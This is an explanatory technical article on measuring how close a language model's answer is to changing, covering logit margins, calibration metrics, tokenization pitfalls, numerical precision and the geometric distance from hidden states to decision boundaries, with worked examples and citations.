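# Using token probabilities and logit margins to measure how close a language model's answer is to changing

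## What the gap between two answers can measure

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a single character such as the letter B. Before each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. When the next token is the answer to a question, the logits show which two answers scored highest, in order, and how far apart their scores are.

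People often take a narrow gap between two answers to mean that the model was close to giving the other one. Engineers already rely on this interpretation. In the routing set-up of *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a small model answers multiple-choice questions, and those with the narrowest gaps get priority for a larger model. Obtaining the gap takes only a single run of the model, but establishing what it measures is harder.

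### One question and its logits

Suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options A oxygen, B nitrogen, C carbon dioxide and D argon. At the point where the answer letter comes next, it computes logits of 12, 14, 11 and 9 for the four letters (these figures are invented). Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The last column of the table also includes the word "The", which is not one of the options but could begin a sentence like "The answer is nitrogen".

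| Token | Logit | Probability, four letters only | Probability with "The" included |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (nitrogen) | 14 | 83.9% | 64.1% |
| A (oxygen) | 12 | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| C (carbon dioxide) | 11 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| D (argon) | 9 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| "The" | 13 | – | 23.6% |

The logit margin is the logit of the best-scored answer minus the logit of the second-best, here 14 − 12 = 2. The probability margin is the difference between their probabilities, here 0.839 − 0.114 = 0.725. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* uses the probability margin, with a softmax over the valid letters only.

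Write z₁ and z₂ for the logits of the two leading answers, p₁ and p₂ for their probabilities, and Z for the sum that softmax divides by. Then

p₁ = exp(z₁) / Z and p₂ = exp(z₂) / Z,

so p₁ / p₂ = exp(z₁ − z₂), and therefore ln(p₁ / p₂) = z₁ − z₂.

The logit margin is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. A margin of 2 always means that the leading answer is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the runner-up. Researchers who intervene on a model's internal states use the same identity to measure the effects of their interventions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for example, the two candidate answers are two people's names.

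Because Z cancels, anything that affects only Z leaves the logit margin unchanged. Adding 1 to every logit multiplies every exponential and Z by the same factor, so no probability changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a single logit therefore has an arbitrary baseline, so a logit of 14 means nothing without the others. Tokens outside the pair also have no effect on the logit margin. Adding "The" as a candidate lowers B from 83.9% to 64.1% and the probability margin from 0.725 to 0.554, but the logit margin between B and A stays at exactly 2. For this reason, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) separates the raw probability of a letter from its probability after rescaling over the letters alone, which excludes the probability the model gives to whitespace, punctuation and opening words.

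*RATIO* (2026) computes the log-odds of one token against all the others combined, ln(p / (1 − p)). This equals z − ln S, where z is the token's logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Unlike the margin, this value changes when more tokens are included. For B, it is 1.65 among the four letters and 0.58 when "The" is added. Converting the top probability alone to log-odds gives this value, which equals the logit margin only when there are exactly two candidate tokens.

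Probabilities also change little near 0 and 1, even when logits change a lot. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives an extreme case, in which raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires adding 9.22 to its logit while the others stay fixed. Two questions can even rank in opposite orders on the two margins. A question with answer probabilities of 82% and 18%, and almost nothing on the remaining options, has a probability margin of 0.64 and a logit margin of 1.52. A question with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has a smaller probability margin, 0.60, but a larger logit margin, 1.95.

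All of this assumes a temperature of 1. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes the temperature T as the number by which a sampler divides every logit before the softmax, so in general ln(p₁ / p₂) = (z₁ − z₂) / T. At T = 2, B's probability among the four letters drops from 83.9% to 59.8%, and its odds over A drop from 7.4 to 2.7. B still leads because temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but not their order.

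### The boundary is a tie

The decision boundary is the set of inputs, or of internal states, at which two answers tie for first place. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for image classifiers. It also applies to a language model that picks among option letters, because both end with a softmax over scores. A logit margin of zero is a tie, so an input with that margin is on the boundary. If someone rewords the atmosphere question until A overtakes B, the logit of B minus the logit of A must cross zero.

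Whether a logit margin of 4 is twice as far from the boundary as a margin of 2 depends on the scale. In a two-option question, a margin of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1, more than seven times the odds of 7.4 to 1 for a margin of 2. The corresponding probability margins are 0.96 and 0.76, so the first is only about a quarter larger. The tie itself is at the same point on all three scales.

A logit margin measures the size of an answer's lead, but how close the answer is to changing also depends on how fast that lead shrinks as the input changes. Suppose one question starts with a margin of 4 and loses 2 with each step of rewording, while another starts at 2 and loses 0.25 per step. The first reaches a tie after two steps and the second after eight, so the question with half the margin is four times as far from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues define the input margin as the size of the smallest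 change to the input that alters the answer. They call a classifier margin-consistent if ranking cases by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. Softmax doesn't guarantee that the two rankings agree, let alone that there is a fixed conversion between the two margins.

The runner-up does not have to be the answer that eventually replaces the top one. In the example, A's logit is 2 below B's and C's is 3 below. If each added remark about greenhouse gases raised C's logit by 1 and left the others unchanged, C would tie with B after three remarks, while A would still be 2 behind.

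The distance the logits move is a poor measure of how much the prediction changes. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) compares raising one logit and lowering another by the same small amount for different pairs of tokens. The prediction shifts if the two tokens hold most of the probability between them, but hardly changes if both are improbable, even though the logits move equally far in both cases.

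### Whether the answer is right

Someone who sees the margin of 2 for nitrogen may have any of three questions, each with its own test: whether nitrogen is correct, whether the model would still choose it after a small change to the question, and whether to believe the model when it writes "I am 90% sure".

Testing calibration means comparing a model's confidence with an answer key. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and does not show which individual answers are right.

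The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, so its accuracy is 75% and the gap is 15 points. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, so its accuracy is 55% and the gap is 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

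AUROC instead measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the 100 questions above, it is 0.61. Relabeling every 90% as 75% and every 60% as 55% lowers the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.61, because the order has not changed. Relabeling every answer as 67%, the overall accuracy, also gives an ECE of zero, but the AUROC falls to exactly 0.5 because the scores no longer distinguish one answer from another.

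Real scores behave similarly. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took a confidence score based on token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and refitted it to known answers with a logistic curve. The ECE dropped from 0.182 to 0.021. The score's AUROC was 0.599, so a reader who saw only the lower ECE would badly overestimate how well the score picks out errors.

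A model's training also affects how well its raw probabilities can serve as confidence. A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce responses that a model of human preferences scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that the later stages harm calibration, even where they improve accuracy.

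### Whether it would survive a change

Stability can be measured without an answer key. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the model's answer to the original wording differs from its majority answer across paraphrases. If a model answered "oxygen" to every version of the atmosphere question, that question would not count as a mismatch. The paper also counts separately how often paraphrasing turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right, which does require an answer key.

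Stable wrong answers are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each wrong answer a model gave when it always chose the top-scored token, then drew 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. On a set of science questions, the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B separated right answers from ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.82, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.63. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46, worse than guessing. Larger models in the same families made fewer ordinary errors, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

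Resampling is a weak test of stability. If the answer is the next token, drawing it 50 times at temperature 1 only estimates a probability that the logits already give. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) has stronger evidence, because 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. A small follow-up with the newer Claude Opus 4.7 found that 36% of such high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding warns that a minority of the items look ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key, although a great many labels would have to be bad to account for the full 48%.

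An answer with a wide margin can also change from one run to the next. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran Qwen2.5-7B 64 times on each GPQA Diamond question, letting it write out its reasoning before the letter. In runs that ended on a different letter from that question's most common one, the median margin was at least 20.4, which is odds of more than 700 million to one. The reasoning in each run almost determined the letter, but the reasoning differed between runs. Across questions, the share of runs with a margin above 10 was about 6 percentage points higher among right answers than among wrong ones. Within a single question, Bahuguna found no reliable difference. This is one small model, but the result is a reason to read a margin as describing the answer only given the exact text before it.

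### Whether the model can report it

A model generates a statement about its own confidence the same way it generates any other text, and the statement need not match the logits. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two across 30 models and eight classification tasks and found that, on average, they were only weakly associated at the level of individual cases.

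Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that a model's stated confidence tracks whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. In four models without written reasoning, the probabilities of the option letters separated right answers from wrong with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence, but stated confidence better predicted the later decision. In models that reason before answering, the letter probabilities were no longer better at separating right answers from wrong, and stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

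A model's stated confidence in an answer is also different from its tendency to keep that answer under pressure. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but was still extremely prone to changing its answers when the user flatly contradicted it.

Comparisons between a model's stated confidence and its logits also depend on how each is measured. For five open models, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the context in which they read the answer's token probability. The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two kinds of confidence shifted by 0.287, which is almost as large as the difference itself (0.304).

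## Reading the gap from a model

Kim and Kang's result shows that anyone who reports a margin has to say how they measured it. The steps below assume access to all the logits, as when a model runs on your own hardware.

1. Write down the answer set, which is the list of answers to compare. Include a refusal if the model could give one.
2. Find the position where the model chooses among them. With a chat model, first apply its chat template, the markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns.
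3. List every token that expresses each answer.
4. For each answer, pool the logits of its tokens with log-sum-exp: take the exponential of each logit, add the results, and take the logarithm of the sum.
5. Subtract the second-highest pooled logit from the highest.
6. Record how much probability lies on tokens outside the answer set.

### One answer, two spellings

Most tokenizers store "2" and " 2" (with a leading space) as different tokens. Ansari (2026) warns in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that the two can have very different probabilities, and that scoring only one gives a plausible but wrong result with no sign of the error in the output.

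In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-it play a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. The prompt attached a described pain to choosing 3 or a described pleasure to choosing 2. For each digit, they pooled the logits of every single-token form, including those that begin with a space or a line break. They then subtracted the pooled logit of 3 from that of 2, so a positive result means that 2 leads.

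Suppose the logits in such a game are as follows (these figures are invented).

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "2" | 13.0 | 27.0% |
| " 2" | 12.8 | 22.1% |
| "3" | 13.4 | 40.3% |
| " 3" | 9.0 | 0.5% |
| "1" | 8.0 | 0.2% |
| All other tokens | – | 9.9% |

The pooled logits are

L₂ = ln(e^13.0 + e^12.8) ≈ 13.60 and L₃ = ln(e^13.4 + e^9.0) ≈ 13.41,

so the margin is 0.19 in favour of 2, which makes 2 about 1.2 times as probable as 3. Comparing "2" with "3" alone gives 13.0 − 13.4 = −0.4, which puts the wrong answer in front. Log-sum-exp is the right way to combine the logits because it adds the probabilities of the spellings. Adding the logits themselves would multiply them.

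Pooled log-odds apply when a program samples from the model at temperature 1. A program that always takes the top-scored token (greedy decoding) would write "3" here, because it is the most probable single token. The gap for greedy decoding is the one between the best token of each answer, −0.4. Temperatures between 0 and 1 fall between these two cases, and one has to divide each token's logit by T before pooling. At T = 0.5, the log-odds between the answers are −0.29, so 3 becomes the more probable answer. Temperature can therefore change the order of pooled answers, although it never changes the order of single tokens.

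The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, times the probability that the model then stops. Ansari asked models for a random number in ranges of up to 100 and computed the probability of each number directly in this way. Without the stopping term, the probability of "1" would include replies that begin with "1" and continue to "17". The margin between two answers is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Ansari leaves out unusual splits, such as "1" followed by "7" where the tokenizer has a single token for 17, so each computed probability is a lower bound. In a check on one small model, the computed probability of any valid number was 15.0%, and 14.4% of 5,000 sampled replies were valid numbers.

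Some researchers instead divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that long answers do not score lower simply for being long. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses this measure for models that take both images and text. It cautions that the resulting differences only approximate log-odds and do not directly measure how often a model would write each answer.

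### Five readings of the same logits

The game above gives five different numbers, depending on what one reports.

| Reading | Value | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 2, full vocabulary | 0.491 | Any token's logit |
| Probability of 2, renormalised over 1, 2 and 3 | 0.545 | Any option's logit, or adding or removing an option |
| Probability margin, renormalised | 0.093 | The same |
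| Logit margin, pooled | 0.19 | Only the logits of 2 and 3 |
| Logit ratio, top two tokens | 0.970 | Their logits, or a constant added to every logit |

The logit margin is the best of these measures of how close two answers are to a tie, because nothing outside the pair affects it. For the same reason, it doesn't show when both answers are very improbable. Bianco and Shiller report two probabilities beside the margin, one over the full vocabulary and one over the pair alone. Comparing them shows whether the model put much of its probability on the two digits.

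The logit ratio is the second-ranked token's logit divided by the top token's. *MARS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to speed up speculative decoding, a text generation method in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. With greedy decoding, the large model replaces the first draft token that differs from its own top choice and discards the rest of the draft. MARS also accepts a draft token that is the large model's second choice if the ratio is above 0.9.

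MARS avoids probabilities on the grounds that softmax exaggerates differences between logits when the logits are large, so a probability ratio overstates the model's confidence. To get a measure that doesn't depend on the overall size of the logits, it divides the second-highest logit by the highest. This ratio stays the same if every logit is multiplied by the same positive number. If Δ is the margin and z₁ is the top logit, the ratio equals 1 − Δ/z₁, and MARS accepts the second choice whenever Δ is less than a tenth of z₁. With a top logit of 20, it accepts the second choice at margins up to 2, or odds of 7.4 to 1 in favor of the top choice. With a top logit of 30, the limit rises to a margin of 3, or odds of 20 to 1.

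Adding a constant to every logit changes the ratio but not the probabilities. In the game, the top two tokens have logits of 13.4 and 13.0, a ratio of 0.970. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves 3.4 and 3.0, a ratio of 0.882, and MARS would now reject a token it had accepted. The ratio also needs positive logits, since −3 divided by −2 is 1.5. Song and colleagues found that the leading tokens in their models consistently had positive logits. Their rule also works well for its purpose. On Vicuna 13B, it raised the average speed-up over ordinary generation to 3.74 times, from 3.12 times with the best competing method. That is good evidence that the rule finds substitutions that do little harm. But the ratio doesn't measure distance, because a ratio of 0.95 can correspond to almost any odds between the two tokens.

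### When the first token is not the answer

The most serious error is to read the logits at a position where the model isn't choosing an answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the common practice of reading option letters at the first token of the reply. The study used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and told the models to give only one letter. For each question, it compared the most probable letter at the first token with the option chosen in the model's written reply, as identified by a trained classifier. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two answers differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% from first tokens and 41.0% from the text. The mismatch was only 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7b.

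Part of the gap came from refusals. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the moral scenarios subject, but its letter probabilities still produced an answer to each. Phrasing habits also contributed. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models always began with a space token and that Gemma 7B usually repeated the word "Answer:" first. Gemma's mismatch rate was 56.8%, and its accuracy was 30.2% when measured from first tokens and 50.8% when measured from the text. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the letter answers slightly more robust to changes in the question, but they were still less robust than the text answers.

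Those models are now old, but later ones show the same failure. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, counted how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter. They repeated the count after prefilling the reply, which means starting it with text, here a stem like "my answer is:", as if the model had already written it.

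| Model | Valid letter on top, MMLU | With the stem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |

The probabilities of the answer letters can still be informative when no letter is the most likely next token. Comparing only those probabilities gives the right answer for Llama-3.1-8B 63.1% of the time without the stem and 68.4% with it. For Gemma-2-9B, the stem raises the figure from 33.9% to 72.1%. Even when a valid letter is the most likely token, it may not be the model's answer, because "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

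Research from 2026 finds the problem in newer models, though in different settings. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that quotes a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asks how many of 100 readers would answer correctly and allows only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On Qwen3-4B, an option letter was the most probable next token in 118 of 120 cases, because the model answered the quoted question before it made the forecast. The median combined probability of the five permitted numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵. Renormalising over those numbers still produced a forecast every time. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted whether a reader would be right with an AUROC of 0.493, no better than guessing.

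In Ansari's random-number task, Qwen3-0.6B in its default mode put a probability of 0.99965 on the marker that opens its written reasoning, which left almost no probability for the digits. A later section covers margins after such reasoning. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave its top opening token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forcing the model to open with a less likely token hardly changed how often it reached the right answer, so the large gap at the first token had little to do with how close the answer was to changing.

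None of these later papers repeats the 2024 mismatch test on current models, so there is no up-to-date rate to compare with the 51.4%. All of them study models with public weights. They do show that even a recent model's first token may not be its answer.

### Checking the position

The simplest check is to let the model continue from the position where the logits are read, on a sample of questions, and compare the answer it writes with the candidate answer that has the highest logit. If the two often differ, the margin doesn't measure the choice the model actually makes. Guo and colleagues recommend reading this continuation and also checking the most probable token.

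They add a check that needs no answer key, called option mass, which is the total probability of the options' first tokens. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning, and all nine models they tested with the forecasting prompt fell below that. However, a low mass doesn't prove that a comparison is worthless. They also examined lm-polygraph, a software library that prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true. On three Qwen3 models, the words "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ on a set of trivia questions, and the library's score, the log-probability of "True", was slightly worse than chance at identifying right answers. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position gave an AUROC of 0.860. The same kind of renormalising had failed completely for the forecasts, so a test against the intended outcome is needed to distinguish the two cases.

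A high mass does not guarantee a valid reading either. Guo and colleagues took a rating prompt that ends without a space and added a space to the front of each option. On Qwen3-4B, the mass rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but all five options now began with the same space token, so the score could no longer distinguish them. One should therefore tokenize each option as a continuation of the full prompt and confirm that the first tokens differ.

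When the reading position is wrong, an answer stem usually helps more than an instruction. On Qwen3-4B, marking off the quoted question and asking the model not to answer it left 43 of 64 cases below the 0.5 floor, while a stem left two. The stem lifted the median above the floor on all nine models. It also raised the AUROC of the Qwen3 forecasts from 0.493 to 0.615, but their average squared error was still larger than that of a constant 50% guess. Because the stem becomes part of the input, the margin applies to a reply that opens with those words.

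### Rounding in the last digits

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can represent are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.05 and 19.95 both round to 20, so a margin of 0.10 becomes a tie. Logits of 20.07 and 19.93 round to 20.125 and 19.875, so a margin of 0.14 becomes 0.25.

*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a median margin of 3.12 over 18,689 positions in generated text. A rounding step of 0.125 barely affects a margin that large, but 1.5% of positions were exact ties, and the smallest margin above zero was 0.125. Rounding distorts the smallest margins most and can even change which token comes first, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out.

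The remedy is to compute the last layer, which turns the model's final internal state into logits, in 32-bit precision and keep the result in that format. Representable values between 16 and 32 are then about 0.000002 apart. Converting bfloat16 logits to 32 bits afterwards does not restore the lost digits, and a 32-bit last layer can't undo rounding in earlier layers. For whole models, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token varied far more in bfloat16 than in 32-bit precision, where it hardly varied at all. If running the whole model in 32 bits takes too much memory, it is safer to treat margins of a few tenths as ties.

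### When a provider returns only some probabilities

Commercial providers often return log-probabilities for only the most probable tokens. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's interface returned the top 20. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, found that GPT-4o's answer letters were consistently among its top 20. Neither paper covers what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic offer for their models of late 2026. Access can differ between models, so one has to check the current documentation for the exact model.

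If both answers are in the list, the difference between their log-probabilities is the logit margin at temperature 1. If an answer is missing, each of its spellings has at most the probability of the last token listed. Suppose the leader has 98% and the twentieth and last token has 0.001%. The margin over a missing runner-up is then at least 11.5 if the runner-up has one spelling, and at least 10.4 if it has three. The probability p of the chosen token also sets a minimum for its margin over any other token, since no other token can have more than 1 − p. A token with 90% leads every other token by at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

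Ahnert and colleagues also tested a method that blocks every token except those of the permitted options, so that each option gets a probability. Like renormalising, this hides the probability outside the answer set. Sampling a few unrestricted replies to the same prompt will show whether the model would have given one of the options anyway.

When log-probabilities aren't available, one can estimate the margin by asking the question many times at temperature 1 and taking the logarithm of the ratio of the top two answers' counts. If 50 replies split 40 to 10, the estimate is ln 4, or 1.39, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.1. If all 50 agree, the other answer could still have a probability of nearly 6%, so the margin could be anything above about 2.8. At a true margin of 5, the runner-up appears about once in 150 replies, so sampling can distinguish small margins from large ones but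 can't rank the large ones.

The sampler's settings also affect the counts. Many samplers use a top-p cut-off, which removes the least probable tokens before each draw, so an unlikely runner-up may never appear, however many replies one collects. In Ansari's data, a cut-off at 95% moved a median of 3.5% of the probability, but all of it came from the unlikely answers. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the counts also mix answers from different lines of reasoning.

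## Turning the gap into a distance

A margin is a difference between two scores. To turn it into a distance, we have to choose what moves and how to measure the movement. The easiest choice is the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer converts into logits. There is an exact formula for how far this state is from a point where the two scores tie. Measuring how far the input text is from producing a tie is much harder.

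### From the hidden state to the tie

Call the final hidden state h. The last layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, known as the token's output vector and written w. The logit of token i is z_i = w_i · h, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The gap between tokens i and j is therefore

z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · h.

Adding a change δ to h changes the gap by (w_i − w_j) · δ. For a δ of a given length, the gap shrinks fastest when δ points directly opposite to w_i − w_j. Each unit of movement then removes ‖w_i − w_j‖ from the gap, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The shortest route to the tie has length

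distance = (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

The states at which i and j tie form a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the formula gives the perpendicular distance to it. The formula stays the same if the last layer also adds a constant to each logit.

Suppose B leads A by 2.0 and C by 3.0, with these output vectors (the figures are invented).

| Rival of B | Gap | ‖w_B − w_rival‖ | Distance to the tie |
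|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A is the runner-up, but a smaller change to the state produces a tie with C. Moving the state by 1.5 in the right direction reduces the gap between B and C by 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0, which closes it. The gap between A and B closes more slowly because their output vectors are so similar that most changes to the state raise or lower both logits together.

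The distance to the nearest hyperplane is exactly how far the state can move in the worst direction before B stops being the top token. For a rival that is farther away, the formula gives only a lower bound on how far the state must move to make that rival the top token, because a third token may already be ahead of both when the rival ties with B. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for language models.

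If every pair of output vectors were equally far apart, the logit margin would be proportional to the distance to the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues found this close enough to true in image classifiers with 10 or 100 classes, where replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary changed the rank correlation with the input margin by at most 0.04. The same may not hold for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. But four option letters form only six pairs, so one can compute the distance between each pair of output vectors once per model. When every question has the same two possible answers, dividing the logit margin by the distance between their vectors changes the units but not the ranking. The formula is exact only for single tokens. If an answer pools several spellings, its boundary is curved and the formula is approximate.

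Liu, Pourreza and colleagues detected wrong answers using the distance used in out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike a model's training data. They scaled the distances by the length of the state, then averaged them over rival tokens and every token the model wrote. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writing out its reasoning, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68, or 0.69 when restricted to the 1,000 strongest rivals. A standard score based on the average log-probability of the written tokens reached 0.63. The advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. These results concern correctness and don't show whether an answer near a boundary is more likely to change.

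### What the last normalisation does

The formula starts from the state as it enters the last layer. Just before that layer, modern language models usually apply RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) show in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* that only the direction of the state affects the logits. Doubling every entry also doubles the root mean square, so the division cancels the change.

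After the division, every state has the same length, √d, where d is the number of entries. For d = 4,096, that length is 64. One can absorb the learned weights into the output vectors and measure distances at this point. If the lengths of 0.8 and 2.0 in the example already include the weights, the distances of 2.5 and 1.5 are 3.9% and 2.3% of the state's length. In general,

sin(angle to the tie) = (z_i − z_j) / (√d × ‖w_i − w_j‖),

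so the state has to turn by about 2.2 degrees to reach the tie with A and by 1.3 degrees to reach the tie with C.

States have different lengths before the division. A state of length 128 is 5.0 from the tie with A and 3.0 from the tie with C. A state of length 256 in the same direction is 10.0 and 6.0 from those ties but has the same logits. Distances measured before the division can therefore be compared between prompts only after dividing each by its state's length, while angles can be compared directly.

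*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the learned weights range from about −1.10 to 81.50 in a Gemma-2 model, which adds 1 to each weight before multiplying. The same movement could become 82.5 times longer along one coordinate and shrink to about a tenth of its length along another. Anyone who reports a distance should say whether they measured it before or after applying the weights.

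Older models such as GPT-2 instead use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, applies the weights, and adds a learned bias (*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, 2026). The bias raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount whatever the prompt, so the angle formula needs an extra term. Some researchers avoid the division by fixing the scale at its value for the original input, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* does. In a model without biases, this doesn't move the boundary, because the scale never affects which token has the highest logit.

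Even a correct distance describes the worst case, in which the hidden state moves straight toward the tie. Zhang and colleagues gave four models questions in which sensor readings supported one answer and a user's claim supported another. When a model chose wrongly, they shifted its hidden state along the difference between the two answers' output vectors. This changed 80.2% of 802 wrong answers, while random shifts of the same length changed none. In 4,096 dimensions, a random shift typically moves the state only about 1/64 of the shift's length along any given direction.

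Real changes to a prompt are neither aimed at a boundary nor random. In the same experiments, adding context moved the state by an average of 35% to 64% of its length, many times the distances in the example above. But on the activity-recognition tasks, only 3% to 8% of the length of the shift from sensor readings was in directions that could affect the four answers, compared with 7% to 17% for the user's claim. For a random shift in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the figure would be about 3%. A state close to a boundary can therefore stay on the same side through large changes to the prompt.

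### When ranking by margin is enough

To rank questions by how easily their answers change, one doesn't need a conversion from logits to distance. Margin consistency is enough, which Ngnawé and colleagues write formally as follows: for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

input margin of x₁ ≤ input margin of x₂ exactly when logit margin of x₁ ≤ logit margin of x₂.

An input is fragile at ε if some change of size ε or smaller alters the answer. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that the logit margin perfectly separates fragile inputs from robust ones at every ε if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

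If inputs rank in the same order by input margin and by logit margin, a logit-margin cut-off can separate the fragile inputs from the robust ones. The cut-off is the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin. Because the rankings agree, every other fragile input has a logit margin at or below the cut-off, and every robust input has one above it.

The two questions from the first section show why it is necessary. The first had a margin of 4 that ran out after two steps of rewording, and the second had a margin of 2 that ran out after eight. If ε is five steps, only the first question is fragile, but any cut-off high enough to flag its margin of 4 also flags the second question's margin of 2, so no cut-off works. Every pair of questions in which the larger margin runs out sooner creates an ε at which the logit margin fails. A cut-off can still work at a particular ε if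 that ε doesn't fall between the two distances in any such pair.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested this on 32 image classifiers, all adversarially trained, which means their training included images altered to fool them. They estimated input margins with an attack that searches for the smallest pixel change that alters an image's label. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. For 30 of the models, the correlations range from 0.68 to 0.85 in the results table, although the highest is listed as 0.86 in the text. A correlation of 0.86 means about 93% of pairs are in the same order.

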